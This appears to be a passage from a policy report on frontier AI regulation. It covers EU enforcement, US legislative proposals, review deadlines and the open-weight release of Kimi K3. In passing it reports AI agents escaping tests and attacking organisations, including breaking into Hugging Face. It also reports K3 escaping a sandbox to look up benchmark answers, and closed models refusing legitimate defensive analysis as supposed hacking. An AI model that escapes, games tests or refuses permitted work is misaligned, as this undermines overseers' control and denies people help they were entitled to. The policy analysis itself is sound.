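The Commission calls informal technical dialogues its "first tool of choice" and plans to use formal powers when these dialogues aren't enough. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Other reports give slightly later dates.

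Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of questions from the Commission. One covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that the safety questions went to about ten developers of the most advanced models, and that Chinese companies also received requests.

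OpenAI and Anthropic received questions too. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that companies' warnings about their own models might be marketing, but that a company shouldn't sell a system it calls very dangerous, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Enforcing this rule would mainly lead companies to stop giving warnings. The rule would also be hard to reconcile with Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic supplied a model it considered dangerous to people who could use it for defence.

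In October the inquiry turned to AI agents that had broken out of tests and attacked other organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated this as the first test of enforcement. The Act may not cover these incidents, because Article 3 excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. But a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Act, though it doesn't apply during testing, does apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

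The official's reading is hard to support from the text, which defines making a model available as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. A model that breaks into somebody's servers has not been supplied to them in any ordinary sense. The reading's purpose is obvious, since it would be strange if a company faced stricter rules for selling a model than for losing control of one. If the courts reject the reading, the Commission will have little power over the internal models that worried so many employees in November.

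In late November, the Commission was still questioning the two companies, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement. The scientific panel first met in person on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. None of these accounts mentions a qualified alert, a formal evaluation, a request to withdraw a model or a fine. The AI Office could have started an evaluation without announcing it, though it could hardly have kept a withdrawal secret.

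### American states ask for evidence

California's SB 53 lets companies design their own methods for managing serious risks, but requires them to disclose those methods and the evidence behind them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes how state bodies can verify the companies' claims and collect incident reports. The aim is to gather evidence now so that legislators can write better rules later. The law has inspired similar frameworks in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315).

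Neither California's law nor New York's lets a regulator halt a release. California can penalise a company that breaks its own published framework, so a company that promises in its framework not to release a certain kind of model risks a penalty if it does. But this also gives companies a reason to promise less. Incident reports are made after something has gone wrong, so they can help prevent later accidents but not the one they describe.

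Disclosure has a practical advantage because a state can require it before anyone knows how to measure the danger properly. The EU's power to withdraw a model is much stronger on paper, but to use it the Commission has to produce an assessment that will withstand a court challenge.

### Proposals for a federal law

Several American proposals would go further than the voluntary review that Executive Order 14409 set up. They differ mainly in who can stop a model.

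OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law in June 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines it provision by provision. CAISI would have to evaluate frontier models before release but could not block them, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. The law would also replace state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that Congress could easily override the state laws years before CAISI had the methods and staff to take over.

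Days later, Anthropic proposed that the government should be able to block or reverse a deployment that fails its tests. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, under which the government would instead license private verifiers to check developers' safety practices. According to *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development.

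Sexton, who works at the think tank Third Way, objects that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide before a launch whether a model should be released. He wants compulsory vetting, by CAISI or by verifiers, and a ban on releasing any model that fails. Such a ban would give a veto to whoever decides that a model has failed, although Sexton writes that the goal isn't to give the government a standing veto. He would soften the veto by putting a time limit on each decision and making it reversible where possible.

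| Scheme | Check before release | Who could stop or reverse a release |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | The company's own risk assessment | The Commission |
| California's SB 53, in force | The company's own, with public disclosure | No regulator |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Compulsory evaluation by CAISI | CAISI could not |
| Anthropic's proposal | Compulsory testing | The government |
| FRONTIER Act | Verifiers check the company, with no required decision on release | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency |
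| Sexton's proposal | Compulsory vetting | CAISI or licensed verifiers, depending on the design |

Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a different bill on 24 September. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Jordan Mills, 2026) reports that it would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A single violation that lasted a year would cost up to about $91 million, which a company with tens of billions in revenue might decide to pay rather than comply.

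*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) suggests that governments could stop a developer that breaks the rules from accumulating the advanced chips it needs for its next model, a penalty that would be harder to absorb. Governments could also require companies to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptably low, before starting a large training run. This requirement would cover models that a company never intends to release, but officials would have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet.

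### If the evaluator is late

OpenAI's default lets the developer proceed if CAISI misses its deadline. The argument for it is the same as for De Mooy's, that officials could otherwise block a model by doing nothing. A large company can survive such a delay more easily than a start-up that is running out of money.

CAISI's inability to block a release also matters less because its reports could discourage one. If CAISI published a report that a model could help a novice make a weapon, customers would hesitate, and a company that released it anyway would be in a very weak position if it was later sued. OpenAI's blueprint relies on this kind of liability for severe harms, but Khan points out that the blueprint states liability only as a principle and leaves Congress to work out the standard. Lawsuits also couldn't make up for the worst outcomes, because no company has enough money to compensate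 the victims of an engineered pandemic.

The main problem with the default is that it becomes weaker as the agency gets busier. Suppose CAISI has two testing teams, each team needs 30 days to test a model, and the deadline is also 30 days. If five laboratories submit models in the same week, as they might when responding to a rival's launch, CAISI can fully test two of them before the deadline, and the other three are released untested. Testing all five would take 90 days. The default would also give companies less reason to support a larger budget for CAISI, and some might time their submissions for its busiest weeks.

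Making every company wait would solve that problem, but it would give officials a great deal of power over competition. They would choose the order of the queue, and the laboratory at the front could launch two months before the one at the back. For hosted models, it would be better to keep the deadline but start the clock only when the developer has provided full access, and to give CAISI enough money for several teams. Sexton wants at least $100 million a year, compared with the $15 million he says it has now. That is little compared with what the companies spend, and it would make the default much less dangerous.

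### What a statute adds to the right to decide

The Commission has a better claim to remove a model than Lutnick had in June. Elected legislators gave it the power openly, the affected company can respond, and judges can overturn the decision. European citizens can also vote for people who would change the law. None of this is the individual consent that Simmons requires.

The strength of the claim depends on the procedure, though, so it is strong for a fine and weaker for an interim order, which rests on a rule that the Commission wrote itself. Those affected also have unequal rights to object. A business that builds its own product on a model can complain to the AI Office about the provider, and the Commission must hear its views before closing any proceedings that follow. But neither Article 93 nor the rules of procedure gives that business a hearing before the Commission takes the model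 away.

Regulators may also lack the expertise to use their authority well. Virkkunen told reporters that the models have become so advanced that they are increasingly difficult to evaluate. A lack of expertise makes a decision harder to justify but doesn't make it illegitimate. An agency's dependence on the companies for its methods does raise a problem of legitimacy if it is so heavy that the companies effectively make the decision. Khan sees this risk in OpenAI's blueprint, under which CAISI would develop its measurements with the firms it measures. She would require public consultation and published reasons for each change, as American law generally does for binding rules.

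Capture of this kind can happen without bribery, because few people understand the subject and they move between the same employers. Of the people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, one now works at Anthropic, another at the California Office of Emergency Services, and a third, Dean Ball, at OpenAI. This movement is another reason to publish an agency's findings. It isn't improper, and an agency that refused to hire such people would know much less.

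People in other countries have the least say in these laws. An EU withdrawal is easier to defend to them than Lutnick's order was, because the people who lose access are mostly Europeans, who can vote. But if the Commission decides that a model is safe enough, its misuse may harm a person in Nairobi who has no vote in the EU. The 2024 proposal to ration chips would extend the problem, since countries without a certified system of AI regulation couldn't import advanced chips. The proposal might work, but it would put pressure on those countries to adopt rules that others had largely written.

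### Asking the public directly

Legislators could bring more people into the decision through a citizens' assembly, a group chosen by lot to resemble the population. Members hear from experts on different sides, discuss the question over several weekends and make recommendations. Ireland held one on abortion before its 2018 referendum. An opinion poll is cheaper, but the people who answer it may never have thought about questions such as what should happen when an evaluator misses a deadline.

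An assembly would be too slow to judge a single release, and its members couldn't check whether a virology test was sound. It would be better suited to questions of value that experts can't settle, such as how much delay to a useful model is acceptable to avoid a small chance of disaster. Legislators could use its answers to set the thresholds and defaults that an agency then applies. The 2023 experiment in which Americans wrote principles for one of Anthropic's models suggests that people can do this kind of work, though it involved no classified evidence.

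The organisers of an assembly have a lot of influence because they choose the experts and phrase the question, so they should not be AI companies or an agency that wants more power. Voters can't remove the members, so their recommendations should not be binding until a legislature adopts them. An assembly can also include people from other countries. If the EU invited Kenyans and Brazilians to sit alongside Europeans, the Commission would at least hear from them before deciding how much risk to accept on their behalf.

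## Kimi K3 and other downloadable models: releases that cannot be undone

The European Commission can ask a company to recall a model, but no order can retrieve copies people have already downloaded. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI let anyone download Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models on many tests. If the release was a mistake, nobody can undo it, so the important decision was the one Moonshot made before publishing the model.

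### Eleven days from launch to download

Moonshot AI, based in Beijing, launched K3 as a hosted service on 16 July and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, the largest of any open model at the time. Moonshot admitted there that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* ranks K3 fourth worldwide on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests.

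As far as anyone outside Moonshot knows, the company decided on its own to publish the weights. Global Times' *China’s Moonshot AI open-sources key infrastructure technologies behind Kimi K3* reports its explanation that open weights make AI easier to get and give users more privacy and control over their data. Moonshot probably had a commercial reason too. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that demand overwhelmed Moonshot's computers within three days and that it stopped taking new subscribers. Once the weights were public, other companies could serve the customers Moonshot had to turn away.

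The weights came out on 27 July with a 47-page technical report. Willison (2026) noted that seven companies were selling access to K3 that same day through the marketplace OpenRouter.

Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 lets anyone who obtains a copy of the model use, alter, pass on or sell it. Companies that sell access to language models need a separate agreement with Moonshot if they and their affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". The licence requires users to obey the law but doesn't list any forbidden uses, and no clause lets Moonshot cancel it.

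Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, compares the model with its rivals on dozens of tests of reasoning, programming and office work, but gives no results on weapons or on how reliably K3 refuses dangerous requests. Four days before the weights came out, the British and American government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, published some evidence on hacking in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). White House officials had told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments, so they may have made an exception for a Chinese model.

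The testers gave K3 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. It never ran its own commands on the target. The best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. On the simulated company network that AISI had used to test Mythos Preview, K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average. The best American models averaged 28.5, and GLM-5.2, previously the best open model at hacking, averaged 11. K3 took over the whole network once in ten attempts. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

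K3 was therefore much weaker at hacking than its general scores suggest, though clearly better than any model people could already download. The testers called their results preliminary. They ran only some of their hacking tests because of how K3 was hosted, and they did not test biology. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that in August, after the weights were out, K3 escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot could use that discovery to improve its next model, but it could not change the copies of K3 that people already had.

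### Trying to take it back

If Moonshot had decided in August that publishing K3 was a mistake, it could have put a stricter licence on the model, but anyone with a copy already had permission to share it on the old terms. Even if a court had let Moonshot cancel those terms, the files would still have worked.

The licence does give Moonshot some power over large hosts, because they need a separate agreement, which could require them to monitor for abuse or to stop offering K3 on request. This could matter a good deal, because few people can run the model themselves. According to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*, the weights take up roughly 1.4 terabytes, and cloud providers and larger companies are likely to be the first to offer K3 at scale. But a small host, or a criminal group with its own servers, needs no agreement.

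Moonshot could also have asked Hugging Face to take the file down. Doing so in the first few hours might have kept the number of copies small, since 1.4 terabytes takes a while to download. By August, it would mainly have inconvenienced casual users, who might have downloaded a copy that a stranger had tampered with.

A national ban stops only people who obey that country's law. Some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei objected on Anthropic's website that this would do nothing to prevent misuse, because people who plan attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. A ban on hosting the model would do somewhat more, since a criminal without servers would have to find a provider abroad, but it would also take the model away from American defenders.

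Nobody can recall copies with the safeguards removed, either. Peter Garraghan, founder of the security company Mindgard, says that people have modified every open-weight model to produce versions that no longer refuse requests. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the usual name for such versions. A host can still add its own filters to K3, but someone who runs it privately can leave them out.

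Developers can make a more lasting change by keeping dangerous material out of the training data, so that removing the model's refusals exposes less. Moonshot did this for hacking with K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, which it launched in October. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the publication of the weights on 5 November. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, a version of K3.1 Pro trained without the filtering solved 90.5%, and the published model solved 81%. The rest of the training therefore more than doubled the score, and the filtering reduced it by about a tenth. Nobody has checked these figures independently, and a determined user could train some of the missing skill back in.

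### What waiting is worth

An example shows why irreversibility matters. Suppose a model brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods and has a 10% chance of proving harmful. If it does prove harmful, a developer that hosts the model can withdraw it after a loss of 30, but if nobody can withdraw it, the loss is 150.

| Decision | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 10 + 10 − 0.1 × 150 | 5 |
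| Wait one period to learn, then publish only if the model is safe | 0.9 × 10 | 9 |
| Host the model now and withdraw it if it proves harmful | 10 + 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 | 16 |

Waiting gives up the benefit of the first period but is still worth nearly twice as much as publishing immediately, because the developer avoids the large loss. Hosting is better still, because people can use the model while the developer learns about it.

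Waiting helps only if the developer learns enough from it, however. If its tests have only a 50% chance of revealing a danger, waiting is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 150 = 2, which is less than publishing immediately. To break even, that chance must be about 71%. The results must also be able to change the decision. Moonshot's eleven days of hosting gave outsiders time to run some tests, but the company had already promised a publication date and kept to it.

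Now suppose that a rival would cause the same harm anyway with probability q. Publishing adds to the harm only if the rival would not have caused it, so publishing now is worth

20 − 15(1 − q) = 5 + 15q.

This is more than the 9 from waiting when q is above 4/15, or about 0.27. If hosting's smaller expected loss shrinks in the same way, hosting is worth 19 − 3(1 − q), and publishing is better than hosting only when q is above about 0.92.

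The most important simplification is the assumption that the rival affects the harm but not the benefits. A rival who publishes an equally dangerous model will usually publish an equally useful one. If that model replaced all the benefits of the first, publishing now would be worth 5(1 − q) and waiting 9(1 − q), so waiting would be better however likely the rival was to act. If it replaced half of the benefits, publishing now would be better only if q exceeded about 0.42.

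The calculation also treats the rival's choice as fixed. If two developers each expect the other to publish, both can conclude that publishing does little harm, because each attributes the loss to the other. This reasoning doesn't reduce the loss, which they might have avoided by agreeing to wait.

The example also simplifies by treating open weights and hosting as equally useful. Many people value open weights more because they can run and alter the model themselves. If that raises the benefit of open weights to 12 a period, publishing now is worth 24 − 15 = 9. Hosting for one period and then publishing if the model is safe is worth 10 + 0.9 × 12 − 3 = 17.8, the best result. Moonshot did roughly this, but its hosted period was very short.

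A hosted release may also be less reversible than the example assumes. White House officials accused Moonshot of training K3 on Claude Fable 5's answers, a technique called distillation. Moonshot had not publicly replied when K3's weights came out. Fable 5 had been on sale for less than three weeks in total before K3's launch, which limits how much Moonshot could have taken from it. But if the accusation is true, K3's published weights contain some of Fable 5's abilities and nobody can withdraw them, even though Anthropic never published Fable 5's own weights.

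### How soon would somebody else publish it?

q depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* estimates that K3 cut the general gap to about three to five months, from an earlier gap of six to nine months, a figure that is disputed. In July, AISI published its first analysis of the gap in hacking ability and found that it had narrowed this year, according to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*. K3 averaged 17 steps on AISI's network, close to the 16 that Claude Opus 4.6 managed in the April tests, when only Mythos Preview did better. By that measure, K3 was at least three months behind the second-best closed model and further behind the best.

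The gap seems to have narrowed again since then. ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reproduces Moonshot's own figures, which give K3.1 Pro a score of 74.7% on ExploitBench. K3 scored 32% when the government testers ran that benchmark in July. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91% and GPT-6 Astra 100%, so the closed models are still ahead.

For a company at the frontier, a lag of three to five months makes q fairly low over a few weeks' wait, because nobody else is likely to publish an equal model in that time. Over a year, q is close to 1. These values support a short delay but not lasting secrecy, as with GPT-2.

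Moonshot's position was different because its nearest rivals also publish their weights. K3 scored 33.3% on Moonshot's own exploit test, and by October an open model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek had scored 85.7%. If K3's hacking ability was the main danger, holding the weights back would have delayed public access to that level of ability by three months at most. This makes the release fairly easy to defend in hindsight. Still, defenders could have fixed a lot of software in three months, and rivals may have moved faster because Moonshot published its methods too.

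Moonshot now has its own rule for such cases. In October it said it aims "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. If "absolute frontier" includes closed models, the rule would let Moonshot publish a model nearly as good at hacking as Astra, without the monitoring and filters that OpenAI puts around Astra. A stricter reading would compare K3.1 Pro only with other open models. K3.1 Pro scored below DeepSeek's model on Moonshot's internal test, but on ExploitBench it scored well above GLM-5.3, which got 54.4%. Moonshot gave no ExploitBench score for DeepSeek, so outsiders can't tell whether K3.1 Pro met the stricter standard. Like OpenAI's clause about rivals, even that standard would depend on what the least careful developer does.

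### The July letter

On 24 July, three days before K3's weights came out, 25 companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir published a letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models. K3's debut prompted the campaign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). More than 70 companies soon supported the letter, and by 3 August Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 270. Google and OpenAI joined, although they offer mostly closed models. Days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported that OpenAI was warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open models.

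The signatories argue that start-ups, universities and public institutions can build on an open model without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. Customers can also keep their data private and avoid depending on one provider. Hospitals lost Fable 5 overnight in June, but no government can switch off a copy of K3 that runs on a hospital's own servers. A release that cannot be undone therefore also protects the people who rely on the model.

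They also argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. The best evidence for this came the same month, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Closed models such as Claude Opus and Fable refused to help the company analyse the attack because their safeguards misclassified the work as hacking, so Hugging Face used open models instead.

The companies also say that open weights let many researchers look for faults, whereas a closed model can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They warn that relying on a few closed models would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They concede that developers lose control of weights after release, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

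These are good arguments for having open models, but weaker ones for publishing the most capable models immediately. The signatories expect organisations to use efficient, specialised models for most tasks and save frontier models for the hardest problems, so delaying only the strongest open weights by a few months would preserve much of the benefit. A delay is a less effective answer to the argument about concentrated power, because if the strongest models are always closed, a few companies will always have models that nobody else can run.

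Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agreed with the signatories about access, competition and customers' control. But he doubted that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argued, a model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute. A software company can sometimes repair a flaw in an afternoon, so Hugging Face's experience is weak evidence about the biological risk.

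He proposed compulsory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation. He acknowledged that testing would have to be global to work, and thought China might cooperate on reducing the risk of biological weapons because they threaten it too.

Many of the replies were about Anthropic's motives. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese open-model company 01.AI, wrote that who hadn't signed was "far more interesting than who did", The Next Web reported. Another critic said that open weights compete with Anthropic's economic strategy. They do, but Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Microsoft rents them computers. Both sides have a lot of money at stake, which is a reason to check their claims carefully but doesn't show which side is right.

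In a more substantial reply, the law firm Mishcon de Reya found Amodei's concerns about cybersecurity credible, but warned that restrictions may favour large AI companies and won't keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated actors. It also noted that some professionals need open models to work with sensitive data and run authorised security tests. The firm is probably right about sophisticated actors such as intelligence services, which have other ways to get these capabilities. Its argument is weaker for criminal gangs, which could rent a server to run K3 but could not have trained such a model themselves.

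Amodei's proposal would also be harder on open models than it first appears. A fair test of an open model has to assume someone will remove its refusals, while a hosted model can pass with the help of filters and monitoring. Open models would therefore start to fail at a lower level of capability. That may be the right result, since the risks differ, but for the most capable models it could amount to a ban on open weights. His critics have reason to ask where the limit would be and who would set it.

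### One developer and every other country

Moonshot's decision to release K3 exposed people in every country to whatever the model makes possible, and hardly any of them had a say. Owning the model gave Moonshot only a weak claim to make that decision, because the release cannot be undone.

China's government has the clearest power to stop Moonshot, and a reason to use it, because K3 could help someone attack a Chinese power grid as easily as an American one. In October, the government proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find software flaws. The draft was still open for comment, and it may be difficult to apply to a general-purpose model that can do these things among many others. The Chinese government also doesn't represent people in other countries, such as Kenya or Brazil.

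The US government has accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips and distilling Fable 5. If the accusations are true, the government has a legitimate complaint about how Moonshot made K3. But K3 would expose Americans to the same risk if Moonshot had bought every chip legally and had not distilled Fable 5, so this complaint doesn't give the government a special right to decide whether the weights should be public.

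Giving every affected country a veto would block many good releases, but if none of them has a say, the most optimistic developer makes the decision, as the unilateralist's curse predicts. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) thought that the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed their marginal risks at the time, but that this could change. He called the decision a difficult matter of technocracy and politics. By July 2026, the models had changed and he had moved to OpenAI, and he described a world dominated by open-weight models as potentially "a dystopian hellscape".

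People in countries without a frontier developer don't all want the same thing. A company in Nairobi may welcome K3 because no foreign official can cut off its access, while a bank in the same city may worry about who else has downloaded it. Both have a claim to be heard before the weights are released.

In the eleven days before K3's weights were released, while the model was still only a hosted service, British and American testers could examine it and publish a warning about its safeguards. This gave outsiders something like a review period, though probably not by design. A better one would last a few months, cover biology as well as hacking, and require the developer to answer the main findings in writing before it releases the weights. The delay would be a modest burden, because most people could use the hosted model in the meantime.

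Governments could impose such a period on their own developers without waiting for a treaty. China could require it of Moonshot and DeepSeek, and the European Union could require it of the French company Mistral. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 model in the same week as K3.1 Pro. People in other countries still couldn't stop a release, but they would have test results and some time to repair their software before the copies spread.
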